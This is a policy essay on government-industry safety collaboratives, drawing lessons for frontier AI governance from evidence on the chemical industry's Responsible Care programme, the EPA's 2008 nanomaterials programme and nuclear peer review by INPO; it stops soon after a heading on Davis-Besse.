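# Government and Industry Collaboratives for Managing Frontier Technology Risk

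## What a government-industry collaborative is and how to tell whether it worked

A government-industry collaborative is a standing arrangement in which companies and a government share the work of reducing a technology's risks. Such arrangements exist in nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. Governments and the developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are now trying to build their own. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, found that researchers draw on all four industries and described their work on domestic safety regulation as quite optimistic. That optimism depends on the older arrangements having worked, and there is less evidence of this than one might expect. For programmes in which industry associations write codes for their members, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*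 (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) called the evidence "scarce".

### From self-regulation to licensing

Arrangements differ in how much of the work the state does. Under self-regulation, companies set and police their own rules, and no public body approves or enforces them. A leading example is Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989 and required its members to adopt. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of the feasibility of different AI controls, also classes the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry consortium, and the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 as self-regulation. Enforcement under self-regulation depends on reputation, contracts and the pressure companies can put on each other.

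Some industry bodies run their own scheme and refer companies that don't comply to a government agency. For example, the National Advertising Division, which polices US advertising, refers advertisers who ignore its recommendations to the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), an OECD review of 23 schemes.

Co-regulation goes further by having an industry body set or police rules under the supervision of a public authority. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), through which power companies write standards for the grid, moved from self-regulation to co-regulation. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) recounts that some companies did not fully follow NERC's voluntary standards, that NERC asked for legal powers, and that Congress granted them in 2005. FINRA, the industry-funded overseer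 of US brokers, works similarly under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Under full state licensing, the government writes the rules and decides who may operate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US nuclear plant operators this way.

Collaboratives fall between the two ends, without sharp borders. Mitch and colleagues found some coordination between government and industry in every regime they studied, including those that the government led. An arrangement counts as a collaborative if companies and the state each have a continuing share of the work, so a consultation before a new rule does not qualify.

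### Five jobs

A collaborative can do one or more of five jobs:

- Inspect members. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) assesses the plants of the US companies that belong to it.
- Pool incident data. Companies report accidents and near misses to a common system so that others can learn from them, as in aviation and nuclear power.
- Perform checks for a regulator. US agencies have used private bodies to police stock exchanges and to certify medical testing laboratories.
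- Write standards. The US Toy Industry Association developed a toy safety standard in 1976, and a later version became a mandatory federal rule.
- Test products. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test frontier models.

A company that helps write a standard gives up staff time and perhaps some influence over rivals. Inspection and incident reporting require it to show its mistakes to competitors or to the state, which is a much larger concession. A company's willingness to sit on a standards committee is therefore weak evidence that it would admit inspectors.

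### Why governments and companies want them

Governments want collaboratives mainly because companies know more. In 1994 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal advisory body on administrative procedure, recommended that Congress consider handing some enforcement to private bodies because companies may have more detailed knowledge of an activity's operational and technical side. An agency working alone can also fall behind. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. They also report that the office enforcing HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while breaches and complaints rose.

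Industry's knowledge does not guarantee good rules. Reviewers found gaps in the cybersecurity standards that the power companies had written when they compared them with those of a leading standards organisation. ACUS advised agencies to count savings on enforcement only where enforcement stays effective.

Companies have their own reasons to collaborate, and the strongest is often their shared reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans who viewed the chemical industry favourably fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's own polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, damaged companies that had nothing to do with it. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one company's accident did to others grew after a major crisis in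 the industry, then shrank after the industry formed a self-regulatory institution. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the whole frontier AI industry would likewise share the blame for the kind of accident many experts expect, which is rare, catastrophic and heavily publicised, like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

Fear of stricter law also motivates companies. In 2010 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule against "bill shock", or unexpectedly large phone bills. The wireless industry revised its own consumer code, and the commission suspended its proposal but reserved the right to act if companies did not comply.

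A common code also gives companies some legal certainty, because they know what others will accept as reasonable care. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of Responsible Care, points out that after an accident a company can cite its membership as proof that it was not negligent. But if outsiders cannot observe what members do, careless companies get the same protection as careful ones.

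### Free riding, capture and the backstop

A free rider is a company that benefits from others' safety efforts without contributing its share. Some free riders never join a scheme but still benefit if it improves the industry's reputation or persuades a legislature to hold off on legislation. In a chapter on trade-association codes published by the National Academies, Jennifer Nash asks why associations impose codes when companies can enjoy many of the collective benefits without joining. She answers that codes have appeared only in industries that citizens and government regard as unsafe or untrustworthy.

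Other free riders are members of the collaborative. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names two further problems that help explain them. Adverse selection means that poor performers join to hide among good ones. Moral hazard means that a company, once inside, does less than it promised because nobody can check. The conditions for both exist in frontier AI. Mitch and colleagues argue that developers racing each other may hold back on security if they believe their peers are not paying for it, and that the strength of this temptation depends on how much a company spends and how much of the common benefit it keeps.

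Capture occurs when an overseer serves the companies it oversees rather than the public. Collaboratives are inherently at risk of capture because the overseer depends on the expertise that makes companies useful partners. ACUS advised against self-regulation where the potential for institutional self-interest is too great. In other cases, it recommended that the industry body follow procedures much like an agency's, with public participation, hearings and a right of appeal. It also recommended that the agency keep enough expertise to audit the body's work, so a government that joined a collaborative to save on experts would still have to pay for some.

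A backstop is a public authority able and willing to act if the collaborative fails. Cullen International's *New benchmark on co regulatory systems for the protection of minors* (2019), a consultancy's survey of European media rules, treats backstop powers as one difference between co-regulation and self-regulation. According to ACUS, the agency should be able to enforce the law itself, review every rule and enforcement action of the industry body, change those rules, and compel the body to apply them to its own members.

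Legal power is only half of the definition, because members have little reason to comply if everyone expects the agency to stay passive. Conversely, the communications commission got a revised code on phone bills with a proposal it never had to finish.

### Activity, conduct and accidents

People may call a collaborative successful because it is active, because its members have changed their conduct, or because there are fewer accidents. Activity, such as meeting, publishing and signing up members, is the easiest of these to document but the weakest evidence of success. A change in conduct could be fixing a fault or delaying a release that members would otherwise have gone ahead with.

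Responsible Care shows how much the three can differ. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices. The association held thousands of meetings and forums a year, and members submitted annual self-assessments signed by their chief executives. But the codes required only programmes and specialised staff, and let each company choose its own targets for reducing pollution. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had not expelled any members for falling short. Over the period they studied, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50 percent. Judged only by its activity and this trend, the programme would have looked very successful.

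King and Lenox compared members with non-members instead. They used federal emissions reports from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They estimated how much a plant of a given size would emit in each year and narrow branch of the industry, then scored every plant by the gap between that estimate and its actual emissions. Companies whose plants emitted more than estimated were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox gave each firm or plant its own baseline. The study is therefore good evidence that members did not improve faster, but it does not reliably show that membership made them worse.

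Barnett and King found that the industry's new institution coincided with less reputational damage from other companies' accidents. Yet membership in its main programme brought no measurable improvement in emissions. An association can protect its members by improving public perception of a problem without fixing it.

The findings on accidents differ from those on emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, followed 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and concluded that Responsible Care reduced accidents. Companies choose whether to join, and whatever leads them to join may also affect their safety, so the study estimated the programme's effect in two ways. The first used regulatory pressure over pollution, which made a firm likelier to join but, they assumed, had no direct effect on accidents at its plants. This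 gave 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year. The second matched members' plants with similar plants of non-members and gave 0.66 fewer. Both estimates favour the programme, but the first is more than four times the second. One could reasonably doubt the assumption behind the larger estimate, since a company under pressure over pollution may overhaul its plant safety at the same time.

Better equipment is a rival explanation for any improvement. King and Lenox note that emissions often drop in steps, when a company installs a new process or a scrubber, and a company may buy new equipment for reasons unrelated to any code. New regulation is another possible explanation. Coglianese and Nash (2006) write that the chemical association drew up Responsible Care around the time Congress was debating changes to the Clean Air Act. The resulting law required firms to list their hazardous chemicals,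 work out how a catastrophic accident might happen and write a plan to prevent it. The association's codes had much in common with the law, so either or both could have contributed to a fall in accidents during the 1990s.

Chance can also make a collaborative look effective. Plants that have an unusually bad year tend to do better the next year, whatever anybody does. Industries often set up collaboratives after a run of failures, so some improvement is likely to follow even if the collaborative does nothing.

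Comparing members with non-members removes some of these difficulties, but it can understate a programme's effect if the programme also influences non-members. King and Lenox found that emissions fell faster across the industry after 1990 and that non-members accounted for the acceleration. The programme may have contributed to this by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

To hold members to their promises, Responsible Care made third-party certification mandatory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010, before and after this change, and found no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. An audit can establish what a company does, but this result gives no reason to assume that an audit alone will make the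 company safer.

A collaborative worked if companies changed their conduct in ways that someone outside the industry could verify, and if harm fell by more than which companies joined, new equipment and new law would explain. British payday lenders did not meet the first condition. They adopted standards in 2012, but a year later the government surveyed their customers, rather than relying on the lenders' own accounts, and concluded that the industry had not regulated itself effectively.

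For frontier AI the second part will often be out of reach. Catastrophic accidents are rare, so several years without one would prove little. Reported incidents may even rise under a good scheme, because members look harder for incidents and disclose more of them. That leaves members' conduct as the main evidence, but a company could keep every promise it made and be no safer if it had promised the wrong things. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five proposals for governing AI and found no consensus on which techniques reduce its risks most effectively.

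| Case | Main job | Public authority behind it | Sanction available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemicals, 1990s) | Writes codes of conduct | None within the scheme | Expulsion, unused when King and Lenox wrote |
| Frontier Model Forum (AI) | Coordinates voluntary practices | None | Reputation, contracts, pressure between companies |
| National Advertising Division | Checks advertisements | Federal Trade Commission | Referral to the commission |
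| INPO (nuclear power) | Inspects members | NRC | Disclosure to the NRC, which can order a shutdown |
| NERC (electricity, since 2005) | Writes grid standards | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Legal penalties |

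## When competitors will keep to a shared safety standard

A company that joins a collaborative promises, along with its rivals, to spend money on safety. Whether it keeps the promise depends largely on how much it would save by breaking it and how much of the resulting harm would fall on others. The example below uses invented figures to calculate how large a penalty must be to deter companies from breaking the promise, and when a company would leave the collaborative rather than face a penalty.

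### An invented example

Suppose six firms of equal size sell the same risky product. Each can save $10m a year by skipping a safety step. Each firm that skips it adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of an accident that would cost the industry $3bn in lawsuits and lost sales, split equally among the six.

One firm's share of the accident would be $500m, so skipping adds $5m (1 percent of $500m) to its own expected loss. The firm saves $10m, which leaves it $5m ahead. The industry's expected loss rises by $30m, and the other five firms bear $25m of that.

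| Other firms that skip | Expected yearly cost to this firm if it takes the step | Expected yearly cost to this firm if it skips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10m | $5m |
| 2 | $20m | $15m |
| 5 | $35m | $30m |

Each firm is $5m better off skipping the step, no matter how many others skip it. But if all six skip it, each faces an expected cost of $30m, compared with $10m if all take it. Real industries have the same problem because, as Lenox points out, the cost of failed self-regulation often falls on the whole industry rather than on individual firms.

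Suppose the six firms now set up a scheme with a 25 percent chance of catching a firm that breaks the standard. The penalty has to be at least $20m to deter this, because a quarter of $20m is the $5m that the firm would gain. If the chance were only 10 percent, the penalty would have to be at least $50m.

Firms may also be free to leave. A firm outside the scheme can skip the step without risking the penalty, so membership has to be worth at least $5m a year to keep firms in. That is enough only if firms that leave still have to pay for breaches they committed as members. If a firm can resign when caught and owe nothing, it can lose only its membership, whose future value would have to come to $20m. The same applies to a trade association whose only sanction is expulsion. Schemes can give firms more to lose in other ways, as nuclear operators do with insurance and peer pressure.

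The number and size of the firms matter too. With three equal firms, each would bear $10m of the $30m and gain nothing by skipping. King and Lenox use similar reasoning to explain why a company like DuPont would join Responsible Care even if others free-rode on it. DuPont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it gains even if it improves that reputation by itself. A start-up with only $100m to lose has much less reason to take part, because skipping adds just $1m to its expected loss, however much damage the accident does to everyone else.

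The example assumes that firms make the decision only once. Firms that deal with each other for years can also threaten to drop the step if anyone else does. A firm that skipped the step would gain $5m in the first year, then lose $20m in every later year in which the others skipped it too. That could deter it, provided rivals could see the breach. But carrying out the threat would mean six firms skipping a safety step instead of one.

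Even a scheme that solved free riding would protect only against losses that the industry expects to bear. Suppose the step cost each firm $40m instead of $10m, and the accident would also do $10bn of damage to people who could not recover it from the companies. Each firm that took the step would then reduce expected losses by $30m for the industry and $100m for the public. The step would be well worth its cost to society, but the six firms would agree to leave it out of their standard because it would cost them more than it saved them. Responsible Care had a similar limit, since pollution harms an industry's reputation only when the public notices.

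### What members of Responsible Care did

In the 1990s, Responsible Care members who broke the program's standards were unlikely to be caught and faced no credible penalty. Members assessed themselves, and the chemical association expelled nobody. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." King and Lenox add that antitrust rules often limit the penalties that competitors can impose on each other. The association relied instead on embarrassment among chief executives, shared values and the exchange of good practice. Based on the invented example, we would expect widespread free riding under these conditions.

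The evidence on pollution broadly agrees. King and Lenox found that members started out dirtier than non-members and improved no faster. In their simpler model, members' yearly improvement was smaller than non-members' by about a ninth of the standard deviation across all firms. This gap was no longer significant when the model gave each firm a separate baseline, but that version relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, as membership grew only from 130 to 160 by 1996. The same comparison between individual plants gave a figure close to zero.

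Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raised two objections to this analysis in their working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* The simpler model did not correct for firms choosing whether to join. This could make the programme look worse than it was if firms joined because they found it hard to cut pollution and wanted help, or better if the firms that joined were going to cut pollution anyway. They also distrusted the figures on plants' changing output, which King and Lenox had used to estimate plant size in earlier years, because a plant whose output fell by 20 percent might report the ratio of new to old output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

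To deal with the first objection, they needed a factor that made a firm more likely to join Responsible Care but did not affect pollution at the plant they were studying. They used pressure on the firm's other plants. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant enters the programme without having faced that pressure. For the full sample, which included firms with a single plant, they used facts such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

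The published version covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of that decline.

Their method assumes that what a company learns while cleaning up one plant does not help it at another. If that is wrong, the results probably make the programme look better than it is, because members' other plants would look cleaner for reasons unrelated to membership. The exact size of the effect is less certain. The working paper, which used a smaller sample, found increases of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution intensity, and only in some of its analyses. Neither version of the paper found that members cut pollution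 more than comparable non-members on average.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also found that members had fewer accidents, which is harder to reconcile with free riding. The smaller of their two estimates is that the programme avoided losses of $180m a year. One explanation is that a company bears more of the cost of an accident than of its pollution. According to their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the accidents were work-related and involved at least one death or three hospitalisations. An accident like that is likely to stop production and bring inspectors to the company's own plant, whereas toxic emissions mostly harm people outside it.

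In the invented example, a firm that would bear half of the $3bn itself would face an expected loss of $15m from skipping the $10m step, so it would take the step without any scheme. It might not know how to do so well, but other members could teach it. On this reading, Responsible Care worked where companies already had good reason to act and failed where they needed to be compelled.

In a 2014 draft of *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic suggest that safety measures may be in every facility's own interest. They found no significant reduction in accidents among the programme's members between 1995 and 2010. Either the benefit went mainly to early members, or the rest of the industry had caught up. If the programme provided knowledge, it is not surprising that its members' advantage faded as that knowledge spread.

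### Adding outside auditors

Outsiders had reason to doubt the industry's self-assessments. In 1992 a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, called 192 facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question, according to Li and colleagues. The association introduced peer reviews of members' management in 1996, but these did not check whether companies obeyed the law. When the campaign group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information.

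In 2002 the association approved mandatory outside certification, which members had to obtain between 2005 and 2007 and renew every three years. The industry could by then argue that critics were describing an old programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to Lenox's research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification.

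The later studies do not show that certification solved the problem. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants owned by members and non-members between 1996 and 2010. It found no discernible effect of certification on average, which matches Li and colleagues' result for accidents.

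Audits can still be useful despite these results. They raise the chance of detecting violations, but this achieves little if the penalty stays near zero. Responsible Care's auditors certified management practices, so a plant could pass without lowering its emissions. Certification also had less to add because US law had caught up with the programme's requirements, as the association itself had recognised by 2002.

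Certification has a better record elsewhere. Li and colleagues cite two studies that found US facilities improved their environmental performance after adopting ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that requires an outside audit. But a certified firm may not follow the standard closely. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied ISO-certified firms in China. Their compliance depended partly on how closely customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected from those customers.

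### Regulators' scrutiny and the threat of law

An association that cannot punish its own members needs someone else to do it. King and Lenox suggest that sanctions should come from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge the members and have no stake in their rivalry. These could be regulators, independent certifiers or the press. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. He says they also usually have impartial checks on compliance and a forum for revising the rules.

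The threat of legislation can give companies a reason to comply with a voluntary scheme even when the scheme itself has no penalties. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger summarise a theoretical study by Dawson and Segerson in which enough firms cut their pollution to keep a voluntary programme credible, even while others free-ride, because its collapse would bring stricter regulation that would cost them more. In this theory, the scheme survives only if the government would actually legislate once too few firms complied.

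Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested how regulators affect whether companies keep a promise to police themselves, using a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep it.

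Short and Toffel explain that close surveillance helps while an explicit threat does not because companies have some motivation of their own to behave well, which regulators can encourage or undermine. Another possible explanation is that threats change which companies sign a pledge. A company that signs only under threat is probably less willing than one that signs freely, and it would have been less likely to comply in any case. Regulators should avoid attaching threats to a pledge if threats weaken companies' motivation. If threats only bring in reluctant companies, they do no harm, but a signature is then weaker evidence that a company will comply than it appears to be.

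Either way, the findings support routinely monitoring the whole industry over pressing individual companies to sign. Monitoring competitors may matter because a company that pays for a safety step can lose business to one that does not. The result for companies with poor records suggests that a pledge may not reform the worst performers, so AI companies that have weakened earlier safety promises would deserve closer monitoring.

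Governments have used both threats and rewards to bring companies into voluntary schemes. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that regulators in Japan and Europe can threaten stricter rules to encourage participation. Mexico's Clean Industry Program rewards certified firms by letting them delay inspections and possible fines. This makes membership more valuable, which the invented example suggests is necessary where firms can leave. But it also reduces the surveillance that Short and Toffel found makes promises more reliable. Money, public recognition or faster permits would be safer rewards.

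The nuclear industry is the usual example of self-regulation that succeeded with a regulator behind it. King and Lenox discuss a history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations by Joseph Rees, who called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox point out that the institute also dealt with fewer companies and that regulation had reduced the competition between them. All three conditions should reduce free riding, so the institute's record cannot show how much the threat of regulatory action contributed by itself.

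### The nanomaterials programme of 2008

In 2008, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried a purely voluntary scheme for nanomaterials, a new technology that uses particles up to 100 nanometres long. Companies were already making these materials, but their effects on health were uncertain. Scientific American's *EPA set to study nanotech safety* describes one worry, that chemical workers might inhale the particles, which would then lodge in their lungs.

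EPA's notice *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (January 2008) launched a voluntary programme with two parts. In the basic part, companies would report information they already had about the nanomaterials they made, imported, processed or used. EPA also invited them to join an in-depth part and test their materials.

Thirteen companies had reported by the July deadline. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes NMSP Interim Report* (2009) states that 29 companies or associations had reported on 123 materials by 8 December, and that seven more companies had promised to report. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, criticized the results in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), calculating that the submissions covered less than 10 percent of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials that EPA thought likely to be in commercial production.

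Far fewer companies volunteered for the more demanding part. Three had agreed to in-depth work by July and four by December. Participation in the basic part more than doubled over the same months, but hardly any companies were willing to pay for new tests.

| | By the July 2008 deadline | By 8 December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported existing information | 13 companies | 29 companies or associations |
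| Agreed to in-depth work | 3 companies | 4 companies |

EPA concluded that the programme "can be considered successful", but admitted that it had not filled several of the gaps in safety data it had hoped to fill. *Interim Report* (2009), a lawyer's account of EPA's conclusions in Technology Law Source, called the response "lukewarm, at best."

Companies had good reasons not to join EPA's nanoscale materials programme. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) gives the programme's purpose as providing a firmer scientific foundation for regulatory decisions. A participant would therefore spend money on information that might justify restrictions on its own products, while a competitor that stayed out spent nothing. Not every participant could have joined to improve its reputation, since two of those on the programme's list kept their names confidential.

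Free riding may not be the whole explanation. Some companies may have had little information to report, or may not have thought of their products as nanomaterials. EPA also did little to discourage companies from staying out. It already had legal powers to demand information and testing, but a year into the programme it was still considering how to use them. It might have done better to announce at the start that it would use those powers on any company that had not reported by the deadline.

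The most useful result for frontier AI is the difference between the two parts of the programme. A government that asks developers to share documents they already have should expect a much better response than one that asks them to run expensive new tests and disclose the results. Developers' early cooperation with the easier request is weak evidence of how they would respond to the harder one.

### The case for voluntary schemes

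The best argument for a voluntary scheme is that it can spread knowledge before a law is possible. The EPA received information on 123 materials in less than a year without having to write a rule. Responsible Care's codes called on members to audit the environmental performance of suppliers and customers and train them where necessary, so good practice could also reach companies outside the programme.

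However, knowledge does not necessarily reach the companies that most need it. King and Lenox cite a study of 16 facilities in which Responsible Care had the most influence on firms that already had some environmental programme, and information flowed more easily among these firms. The study was small, but together with Short and Toffel's finding about poor compliers, it suggests that voluntary schemes do most for companies that are already trying and little about careless competitors. Such schemes can still be worthwhile if the leading companies are also the ones most likely to cause a catastrophe, which may be true of frontier AI.

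Defenders can also reply that members differed from non-members from the start. King and Lenox suggest that members may have reported their emissions more cautiously or accurately, and so looked dirtier than they were. Members' slower progress might then reflect diminishing returns. But this does not explain why King and Lenox still found no benefit after giving each plant its own baseline, which removes any such difference that stays constant over time.

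*Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) describes a similar dispute over EPA's 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut toxic emissions voluntarily. An early study found significant reductions, but researchers argued in a later study that the effect vanished after allowing for changes over time.

Anyone evaluating an AI collaborative may have even less evidence. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study Responsible Care partly because many chemical companies had not joined it. They note that in industries with only a few large firms, almost all of them typically join at the same time, which leaves no non-members for comparison. King and Lenox also relied on plant-level emissions figures that federal law had required since before the programme began. The founders of an AI collaborative could make a later evaluation possible by recording, before anyone signs, what each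 developer already does, such as which tests it runs before release and how often it delays a model because of them.

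## How nuclear operators inspect one another

Staff from US nuclear operators inspect other companies' plants in peer reviews organised by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The operators' chief executives see one another's grades from these reviews, and the grades also affect what each plant pays for insurance. If INPO cannot persuade a plant to improve, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close it.

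### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

In 1979, equipment failures and a mishandled emergency response caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident had only very minor effects on the health of people nearby, according to Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (2026). But *Three Mile Island* (2019), a history of the accident, calls it "the single most important event" in fifty years of US nuclear regulation.

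Until then, the utilities had worked largely in isolation. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's account of INPO based on well over a hundred interviews, describes each of them behaving like an "island unto itself". They learned from the accident that one company's mistake could force them all out of the nuclear business, since the country had other ways to generate electricity. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told his counterparts at other utilities.

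A presidential commission investigated the accident and recommended strict federal standards. It also told the industry to set and police standards of its own. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded INPO as a non-profit organisation.

According to *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012), INPO's founders first wanted directors from outside the industry, but others argued that utilities would not accept such a board as legitimate, and INPO ended up with a board of industry executives. The utilities also fund INPO in proportion to the number of reactors they own. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial about companies that fund it. INPO's independence therefore depends mostly on how the inspections work and on who else can act on the results.

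### An evaluation from start to finish

*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) gives the fullest public description of the process. The commission was investigating the 2010 spill and considered whether oil companies should copy INPO. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO evaluated each site every two years.

For each inspection, INPO first put together a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest joined for that one inspection from utilities other than the one being inspected. These visitors brought current knowledge of how plants work, and took home what they had learned. INPO paid its staff about as much as the industry did, which government agencies can rarely afford. Its 2010 budget was $99m, or slightly less than $1m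 per reactor.

The team spent two weeks studying data that the plant had sent in advance, then two weeks on site. It examined operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and how well the plant found and corrected its own mistakes. It also watched the plant's staff work on a simulator. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to work only to satisfy them. After the visit, the team took a week to write its report and perhaps another to review it with INPO's president.

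INPO presented its findings to the utility's chief executive in front of the company's other managers. The plant had to respond with a plan for fixing each problem. INPO followed poor performers more closely and could arrange help from other plants. If a finding was useful to others, INPO posted it on a private website without naming the plant.

Each site also received a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. About 40 percent of sites received a 1, 40 to 50 percent a 2, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. At an annual conference, INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and showed them every site's grade. A chief executive whose site received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner that evening, in front of everyone at the conference, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1.

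One chief executive described this to Rees as "management by embarrassment", adding that "none of us want to be viewed as a poor performer among our peers." The method suits a small industry whose leaders meet every year and care about each other's opinion. It also puts the pressure on chief executives, who control the budget and can act on a critical report when a plant manager may lack the money or authority to do so.

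### Liability, insurance and the threat of closure

INPO cannot close a plant, but its members have other reasons to follow its recommendations. The first is that they help pay for each other's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every reactor owner must contribute, up to a limit. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) put the coverage the Act required at about $660m.

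Sharing liability gives each operator a reason to care how the others run their plants. But a careless operator pays only part of the cost of its own accident, and the Act limits the total that the operators can owe, so shared liability alone could encourage free riding. Operators also need to observe each other and penalise carelessness, which they do through INPO's inspections and the industry's insurance.

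Reactor owners insure their own property through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company owned by its policyholders. NEIL covers losses such as damaged equipment, decontamination and interrupted power production. NEIL's staff may view the grades at INPO's office but may not take copies. Sites with top grades pay lower premiums.

An owner that leaves INPO also risks losing its NEIL insurance, whereas Responsible Care had no comparable penalty. The owner would have to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would obtain equivalent oversight. The Deepwater Horizon commission expected that NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing the owner's cover. No owner had left INPO by the time the commission reported.

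The most serious threat is closure by the NRC. INPO met the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. But in 1991 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the NRC did not routinely use INPO's evaluation reports, and noted that the agreements between the two were not legally binding. The NRC's ability to act on what INPO knew therefore depended partly on INPO's willingness to report problems.

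### Peach Bottom

In December 1984, INPO began reporting pervasive safety problems at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. Taylor and Wolak, drawing on Rees, write that INPO found managers unwilling to enforce standards and the company unwilling to support the necessary changes. INPO evaluated the plant again twelve months later and still found serious problems. Its president, Zack Pate, then wrote a stern letter to Philadelphia Electric's chief executive and met him privately, but INPO still found many faults in a further evaluation.

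INPO counted 431 shortfalls in one review, 141 of them involving personnel performance, according to the campaign group TMIA. Pate warned the company that this would not improve "until you personally acknowledge the need" for change.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. TMIA records that its operators had been sleeping on the job, playing video games and having rubber-band fights. INPO had already been warning the company for more than two years, so neither INPO's inspections nor the company's standing with other utilities had been enough to correct the problem.

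Even the closure did not immediately change the company's leadership. INPO visited again in October 1987 and found little evidence of action to hold corporate management accountable. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for restarting the plant, INPO convened a panel of industry experts, who condemned the plan as seriously flawed. In 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms, and the plant became safer and more reliable.

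The Deepwater Horizon commission treats this as the moment INPO proved its power. It also credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown order, which suggests that the warnings at least reached the regulator. But the company had resisted INPO while its plant was running and gave way only when it needed the NRC's permission to restart. INPO's own contribution was detailed knowledge of what was wrong and an industry panel whose verdict the company could not easily dismiss as a regulator's misunderstanding.

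A collaborative for frontier AI should decide in advance how long a member may ignore serious findings before the overseer must inform the government. INPO's persistence with Philadelphia Electric may have seemed reasonable at each step, but a badly run reactor kept operating in the meantime.

### Secrecy and Davis-Besse

INPO originally sent its evaluations to the whole industry to shame the worst performers. Rees read dozens of these reports, found their wording restrained and diplomatic, and concluded that INPO's staff were "pulling their punches" because chief executives worried about the risks of blunt written criticism. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a later head of INPO, told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the change made discussions more candid.

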